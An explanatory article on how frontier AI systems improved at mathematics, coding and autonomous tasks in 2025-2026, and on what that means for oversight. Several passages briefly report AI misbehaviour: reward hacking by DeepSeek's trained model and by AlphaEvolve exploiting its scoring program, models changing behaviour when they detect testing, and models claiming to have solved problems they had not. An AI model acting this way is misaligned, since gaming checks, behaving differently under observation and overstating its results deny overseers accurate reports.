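# Advances in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation in frontier AI systems during 2025, and what they mean for oversight

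## What are frontier AI systems, and where did they stand at the start of 2025?

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, together with the software around it, that ranks among the most capable of its time. In 2025 the leading ones came from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and most people used them as chatbots. That year they improved most in mathematics, writing software, and carrying out longer tasks without help. These improvements made it harder to check what the systems were doing and to decide who should be held responsible for the results.

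A general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as summarising a contract, translating a letter and writing computer code, whereas a chess program does only one. The model is the trained core of a larger system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat interface and web access to several models, including GPT-5. Often one organisation, the developer, builds the model and another, the deployer, puts it to use.

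### How developers build a model

A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Developers train the network on examples instead of writing rules for it. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little.

The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model for use. It includes further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs so that the model produces more like them. In mathematics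 and programming, a computer can often check the answer and give the reward automatically, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

For years developers made most of their progress by scaling up pre-training. More recently they have gained more from post-training, especially from reasoning models, which they train to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a strained justification for every line, such as that a sugar cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

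The extra steps use computing power each time the model is run. Engineers call running a trained model "inference", so this computing power is called inference compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used in training. More of it usually helps on hard problems. For instance, a model named s1 did substantially better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions when researchers allowed it more computing time per answer. A model's ability is therefore no longer quite fixed when training ends, and a test score means rather little unless one also knows how much inference compute the model used.

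### From model to agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on its surroundings, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, carries out its actions and returns the results to it in a loop.

Suppose a programmer gives an agent a bug report that an online shop is rejecting a valid discount code. The scaffold passes the report to the model, which outputs a command to open a file. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input. The model then writes an edit, which the scaffold applies, and outputs a command to run the project's tests. Two tests fail. The scaffold sends the error messages back to the model, which tries a different edit. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches its limit of time or computing power. The programmer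 may look only at the finished change.

The model in this example only produces text, which the scaffold turns into actions. The scaffold therefore largely determines what the agent can do. The same model can do better with one scaffold than with another, so evaluators have to allow for the difference. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold, then runs the real test.

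### Benchmarks and two ways they fail

Most claims about AI progress are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems.

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, which happens easily because developers collect that data from across the internet. A contaminated model may recall an answer it was supposed to work out. Outsiders can seldom tell how large the effect is because, as Bengio and colleagues note, most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it. As indirect evidence, *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which reasoning models' performance dropped by as much as 65% after researchers rephrased the questions. That is the extreme case, and memorisation is only one possible explanation,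 since the models might also rely on shallow patterns in the wording. But a score that depends so heavily on phrasing is a poor guide to ability.

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. By 2025 leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, so there was little room left to show that a newer model was better.

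Saturation can also make estimates less certain. METR reports a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. Estimating it requires some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. In January 2026, METR (2026) observed that its margins of error, historically about a factor of two in each direction, were widening as its tasks began to saturate. Anthropic's next large model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that METR's interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit for the model's time horizon. Saturation can therefore hide how good a model has become, unlike contamination, which makes a model look better than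 it is.

### The starting point in late 2024

In mathematics, the best systems at the end of 2024 performed inconsistently on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school pupils. They solved about 10% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark whose problems take experts hours or days, according to *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025).

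AI systems were further along in software. Bengio and colleagues put the best result at about 40% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and other small-to-medium programming tasks. The best result had been almost zero at the beginning of 2024.

Agents could manage only small tasks in limited demonstrations. The Key Update starts from a 50% time horizon of 18 minutes, presumably for an earlier model from autumn 2024, while the article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gives about 40 minutes for January 2025. By either figure, a job that would take a skilled person an afternoon was well beyond agents' abilities.

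### What the International AI Safety Report found

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest the field has to an agreed scientific summary. Governments started the project at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl are the lead writers of the second edition. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback. The writers had full discretion over the content, and they make no policy recommendations.

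The first edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025. By October, Bengio and the other writers had decided that a yearly publication could not keep pace, and they issued the First Key Update. The second edition followed on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Its evidence stops at the beginning of December 2025, so it is a good source for that year but not for later developments.

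The two documents agree on the central finding that capabilities kept improving in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues single out mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. Leading systems reached gold-medal scores on Olympiad problems, and the best result on SWE-bench Verified passed 60%. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The Key Update gives a longer figure of "over two hours" because it uses a 50% success rate, while the half-hour figure uses 80%.

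In their article, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl stress that the gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify. This fits the training methods, since automatic rewards require answers that can be checked automatically. It is unclear how much of the progress extends to work that no program can check. Larger models were not the main cause of the gains, but developers were still building them. The four largest training runs up to that time were all for models published in 2025.

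Bengio and colleagues call the performance of these systems "jagged", because a system may excel at a difficult task and fail at one that looks easier. Systems that solved Olympiad problems still miscounted objects in a picture and reasoned badly about physical space. Adding irrelevant information to a mathematics problem could lower their accuracy significantly. Agents had trouble recovering from small errors in long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail one. A supervisor cannot safely assume that a system that succeeds at hard work will also get the easy parts right, as they reasonably could with a human colleague, so they cannot check only the steps that look difficult.

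In the Key Update, Bengio and colleagues state that longer operation, better tool use and step-by-step problem solving create new challenges for oversight, particularly where systems work with less human supervision in high-stakes settings. The second edition explains that a person normally reads a chatbot's bad advice before anything happens, whereas an agent acts on the world itself and its mistake can do harm before anyone can step in. This argument is convincing, but it rests mostly on how agents work, and neither document measures how much oversight people actually lost. The Key Update also cites experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Most of that evidence came from laboratories, and Bengio and colleagues were unsure how far it applied to ordinary use.

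### Oversight and accountability

The second edition's glossary has no entry for "oversight" or "accountability". It defines "control" as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including adjusting or halting it, and "human in the loop" as an arrangement in which people review and approve actions before they take effect. Human oversight, which is broader than both, is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

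Oversight is thus a practical ability that someone has or lacks while the system is running, whereas accountability is a relationship between people that matters most once something has gone wrong. Either can exist without the other. The programmer with the discount-code fault might approve a change too long and intricate to follow. If the shop then charges customers twice, the programmer's employer may have to explain and pay, although nobody there could have caught the error. Conversely, a company could watch an agent closely and be able to halt it at any moment, while its contracts leave unclear whether the developer or the deployer must compensate people the agent harms. Bengio and colleagues list liability for agents among the open problems for policymakers, especially where several agents interact and it is hard to establish when and how a failure occurred.

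### The field in December 2026

Newer systems have since overtaken the ones behind all these 2025 scores in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation. The time horizon was about two hours in August 2025, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the company's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, though unlikely to be able to automate AI research and development fully. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), summarises a METR study as finding that progress at Anthropic has been running at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible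 range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Performance is still uneven. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

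## How were models trained to become better at mathematics and code?

Developers made most of the 2025 gains by having models practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and by letting the finished models use more computing power on each question. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually detailed account of how this works.

### Practice with automatic marking

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts with a question that has a known answer, or a programming task with tests. The model writes several answers, which differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests, and gives 1 point for success and 0 for failure. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the successful answers more likely and the failed ones less likely.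 The cycle repeats thousands of times with new problems.

The algorithm needs to know how hard to push each answer up or down. DeepSeek's method, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name Group Relative Policy Optimization, gives each answer an "advantage":

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards of all answers to the same question. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give other values:

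| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare correct answer changes the model a lot, while one more correct answer to an easy question changes it very little. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero in these cases, so programmers add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns only from questions it gets right some of the time, and developers have to keep finding harder ones as it improves.

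An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. This is difficult when the model may later revise what it has written. Comparing finished answers with one another avoids the need for this prediction and saves the memory the second network would use. But the quality of the comparison depends on the group of answers sampled, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often sample far more answers per question for this reason.

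The reward depends on the result, not the reasoning. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so when a chain of thought contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely too.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), later published in Nature, applied this method directly to a base model, without first showing it worked solutions, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

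The model's answers also grew longer during training, although it was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Guo and colleagues present this as reasoning that emerged by itself. It may have come partly from the base model's training data, which they report included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

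R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected answers, including ordinary writing. The score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%, but the AIME score rose only to 79.8%, so nearly all the mathematical ability had come from the earlier practice with automatic marking.

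The AIME score probably overstates the model's ability somewhat. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models did worse on the 2025 examination than on the 2024 one, although people did better, which may mean that the 2024 questions had leaked into training data. But leakage in pre-training can't easily explain the rise from 15.6%, because the base model had already been trained on the same data.

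### More computing power per answer

A developer or user can use inference compute for a longer chain of thought, several parallel attempts, or both. R1 lengthens its chain of thought without being told to, writing more tokens for hard problems than for easy ones, though Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still overthinks some simple questions.

Parallel attempts help because a model that usually fails at a problem may still solve it once. If it solves a problem 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But somebody has to find the correct answer among the ten. For code, a program can run the tests on each attempt and keep one that passes. For a numerical answer with no answer key, the usual method is a majority vote, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting fails when the model makes the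 same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. A separate model can score the attempts and pick the best, but the result depends on how well that model judges.

Ten attempts also use about ten times as much compute as one, so two scores are comparable only if the number of attempts and the method of choosing among them are the same. Bengio and colleagues note that by 2025 leading models typically combined reinforcement learning with more inference compute, and credit these techniques for advances that included gold-medal Olympiad results.

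### Why mathematics and code gained most

A program can quickly compare a number with the correct answer or run a test on code, so a developer can mark millions of answers cheaply. DeepSeek trained R1 on 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 real software bugs, along with science and logic questions. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine, so the mathematics training covered only questions that a simple program could mark.

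R1's coding results were similarly divided. It ranked above about 96% of participants on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but fixed only 49.2% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Guo and colleagues explain that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because evaluating each attempt takes a long time, which slows training. As a result, R1 was not a huge improvement over their previous model on these tasks.

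Writing is harder still, because no rule can distinguish a good essay from a bad one. DeepSeek trained another model to score writing, but found that long training against it could lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained gets higher scores without doing the task better. DeepSeek therefore used these scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training.

Because this training depends on checking answers, progress should be fast where checks are quick and reliable, slower where they take hours or days, and slowest where success is a matter of judgement. METR's 2026 finding that models were poor at designing new evaluations is consistent with this. New tools can make more tasks checkable, though. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that pair a general-purpose model with a program that verifies each step of a proof. Such systems would allow the same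 training on the proofs that DeepSeek left out.

### Does this training add ability or reliability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. This is ordinary accuracy when k is 1, and when k is in the hundreds it estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

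The trained models did better when each model had few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew, in mathematics, code and questions about images. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate that figure, so the researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it solved in a set of school-level questions. For 24 of them, at least one chain of thought was valid. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the results in code, where guessing past every test is close to impossible.

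The advantage formula gives a reason to expect this. A question on which every attempt fails provides no training signal, so training has to start from something the base model already does occasionally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also argues that, without outside help, the training mainly shifts probability among answers the model already produces. However, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger one, clearly expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

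One reply is that the experiments stopped too early. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes work arguing that, with unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, reinforcement learning can find solutions that are new to the model. According to the survey, the current consensus is that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model is to solving the task. Yue and colleagues left open whether models trained in much larger runs would overtake the base model.

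*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reply, based on how pass@k is calculated. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one success in eight attempts, p is about 1/8 and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More practice on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, and the model can then lose rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised single-attempt accuracy on two difficult benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

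Yuan and colleagues also followed individual problems. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number became unsolvable, so the total fell despite the gains. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. DeepSeek's formula would give no training signal when every attempt at a problem fails. The result presumably depends on a different scoring rule, in which a wrong answer earns −1 and becomes less probable even if all the others are wrong too.

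In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get past the dead zone. They found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it a few solutions from a teacher model, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged across five model settings, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that the limit is not fixed. But the new material came from a teacher, so Yue and colleagues would also have predicted this result, as an effect of distillation.

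The two sides may disagree less than their wording suggests. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability on single steps can by itself let a model solve new problems, because the chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts, which any practical test would record as never. If its reliability rises to 95% per step, with no other change, it succeeds about once in 13 attempts.

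Yue and colleagues seem right about the standard training method, but their findings do not seem to establish a permanent limit on what training can achieve. All three sets of experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for the model behind R1, so they are weak evidence about training at the frontier. Users benefit from the training either way, because they seldom have 256 attempts and a perfect way to choose among them.

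### Does reasoning collapse on harder puzzles?

Shojaee and colleagues, then all at Apple, tested the limits of the new reasoning with puzzles that a researcher can make gradually harder. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255.

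"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not write out long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on moderately difficult puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles neared that level of difficulty, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, though they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help. Bengio and colleagues interpreted the study as a sign that success may rest on sophisticated pattern-matching.

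*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows full solutions for only 12 or 13 disks. The Apple team had also included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of passengers and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

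The objection about River Crossing is clearly right, and the revised Apple paper drops the disputed cases, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. The output limit explains much less of the collapse in performance. Solving the eight-disk puzzle takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that models typically made their first illegal move in it at around move 40. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limits and suggested that models were cutting long answers short. That may explain unfinished lists of moves, but not an illegal move near the start.

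*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so it didn't need to produce long answers, but it still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth without end. In River Crossing, when given only solvable cases, the model handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few routes work. These results suggest that the critics were largely right about River Crossing but largely wrong about Hanoi.

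The collapse in accuracy also appears in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy often dropped by more than half past a certain difficulty. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. Stronger models have come out since, so the difficulty at which accuracy drops has probably changed.

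A small, constant error rate is enough to make a model's success rate drop abruptly as disks are added. Under the formula Utsho and colleagues use, a model that makes each move correctly with probability p and never repairs a mistake completes L moves with probability of about pᴸ. At 99% per move, it would solve 5 disks 73% of the time, 7 disks 28%, 8 disks 8%, and 10 disks about once in 29,000 attempts. Utsho and colleagues expect true reasoning to fade gradually, so they read an abrupt drop as a sign that models rely on rules of thumb, but their formula makes that inference doubtful. A constant error rate would also explain why giving models the solution procedure did not help, because the difficulty would lie in carrying out the steps, not in finding them. It doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

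Later papers also find that models struggle with long sequences, but they disagree about why. *LEAD* (2026), which used Hanoi and another of Apple's puzzles, attributes many failures to execution errors and finds that models need to break the task into parts to stay stable. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) puts more weight on short-sighted early choices, from which models that reason one step at a time rarely recover. Failures fell substantially when the system had to compare whole sequences of future moves before acting. Apple's tests excluded both this procedure and tools, because Shojaee and colleagues wanted to measure the model's own reasoning. An agent with a scaffold can have both, and could solve a puzzle like Hanoi by writing and running a program.

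## What did AI systems achieve in mathematics?

DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, but by July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI could write proofs good enough for a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

### The 2025 Olympiad

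The Olympiad has six problems, worth 7 points each, split across two sessions of 4.5 hours. Contestants must write proofs without a computer. In 2025, gold required 35 of the 42 points. That year, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

Both companies' systems scored 35. They solved the first five problems completely and failed the sixth, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that only 6 pupils got full marks on the sixth problem and 55 others got some points, so about 90% of the pupils got none.

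Neither system used tools, and both wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the time limit. Google's was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, explain that Google trained it on theorem-proving data, gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints on approaching Olympiad questions. OpenAI said it had not optimised its model for the Olympiad. The two systems may therefore have reached the same score with different amounts of preparation.

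The grading also differed. Google entered officially, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its solutions by the criteria they use for pupils. OpenAI did not enter, but had three former medallists grade each proof independently and agree on a score, and it published the proofs. The official grading is stronger evidence, because a company that chooses its own graders might choose lenient ones, but anyone who doubted OpenAI's score could read the proofs. In both cases the graders judged only the finished work, so outsiders had to take the companies' word that their systems kept to the time limit and used no tools. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the Olympiad's review did not cover Google's system or processes.

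A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. The 2025 systems needed no translation and far less time, but their proofs were harder to check because an expert had to read them. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was focusing on reasoning in natural language.

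Other developers soon caught up, and the Olympiad no longer separates the best systems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that basically every frontier model had won gold at the latest contest.

### Three ways to mark mathematics

Olympiad graders read whole proofs, but most mathematics benchmarks check only a final answer. On AIME, each of the 15 answers is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the much harder FrontierMath, it is a number or another object that a program can check. Like the rewards in R1's training, this kind of marking doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. A model can work out some small cases, notice a pattern and assume that it continues, which often gives the right answer but doesn't prove it. The formula n² + n + 41, for example, produces a prime number for every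 n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

A human grader would notice the missing argument and can give partial credit for a good idea. But grading takes expertise and time, and two graders may disagree about how serious a gap is.

The remaining option is a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes this as a proof checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the proof is written as computer code, and a core program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. The kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove.

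These methods can give very different impressions of the same model. In spring 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave 11 leading reasoning models the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad and had experts grade the full proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with about 25% of the points, and most of the others got less than 5%. Google had reported that the same model scored about 87% on that year's AIME.

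Part of the gap arises because the USA Olympiad is harder than AIME, which pupils have to do well on to qualify. But the graders also found faults that a final-answer test would miss. Models dismissed essential steps as obvious and generalised from small cases. They also nearly always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas a pupil who is stuck usually knows it. When other models did the marking, they gave scores up to 20 times too high.

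The same researchers help run MathArena, a website that tests models on new competitions before the questions can leak into training data. In July they tried publicly available models on the International Olympiad's problems. Each model made 32 attempts per problem and picked its best one for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro again came first, with 13 of the 42 points, but bronze required 19. A few days later Google announced 35 points for its unreleased system. Human experts graded full proofs in both cases, so the gap cannot be due to the marking method. It is probably due to Google's additional training and inference compute. The gold-medal results came from systems that almost nobody could use yet, and OpenAI expected to wait "many months" before releasing its own.

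### The first uses in research

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems have no known solution to check answers against, so somebody has to judge whether a new result is right. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on problems where results are easy to check. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its output. Gemini models then propose changes, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

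AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The textbook method takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Anyone can confirm it by multiplying out the formulas. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known result in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

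AlphaEvolve produced constructions, meaning explicit objects with some desired property. It could find a better arrangement of spheres, for example, but could not prove that no better one exists. The scoring program also had to be free of loopholes. The mathematician Terence Tao, who later tested AlphaEvolve with colleagues, found that it was very good at exploiting weaknesses in the scoring program, a form of reward hacking.

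The research group Epoch AI has since built a benchmark on the same principle. *FrontierMath* now includes open problems for which a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a table of 668 rows and 668 columns containing only +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians had not found one when Epoch AI chose the problem, but a computer can check a candidate almost instantly.

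In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers, and Weil deleted the post.

Labels on Bloom's site had been outdated before. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems there changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Finding those forgotten papers was useful, and GPT-5 was evidently good at it. The mistake was to treat an "open" label as evidence that nobody had solved a problem. Checking the proofs would not have revealed this mistake, because the claim about GPT-5 could be false even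 if every proof was correct.

AI did contribute to new solutions soon afterwards. A timeline on Lean's website lists, under January 2026, proofs that people and AI systems developed together for previously open Erdős problems. It also records that a system called AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for university students.

### From competition problems to the Riemann hypothesis

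In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems. It said there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade, and put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. But Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

A much larger release on 6 October did include the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI considered 63% of those results full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems attempted. The model used an average of about three hours of computing per result. That success rate would be extraordinary for a mathematician, but someone who gave the model just one of these problems should still have expected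 it to fail.

Translating existing proofs into Lean also became much faster. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 years of combined work and was about 500,000 lines long. In September 2026 an Anthropic model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), this completed a well-known list of 100 theorems that had been a formalisation benchmark for 20 years. The same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company had fully formulated its results in Lean. The proof shows that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

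Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis states that, apart from its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the zeta function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is exactly ½. The function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version for a wider family of functions. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof therefore shows what an expert and a model could do together, but is weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone.

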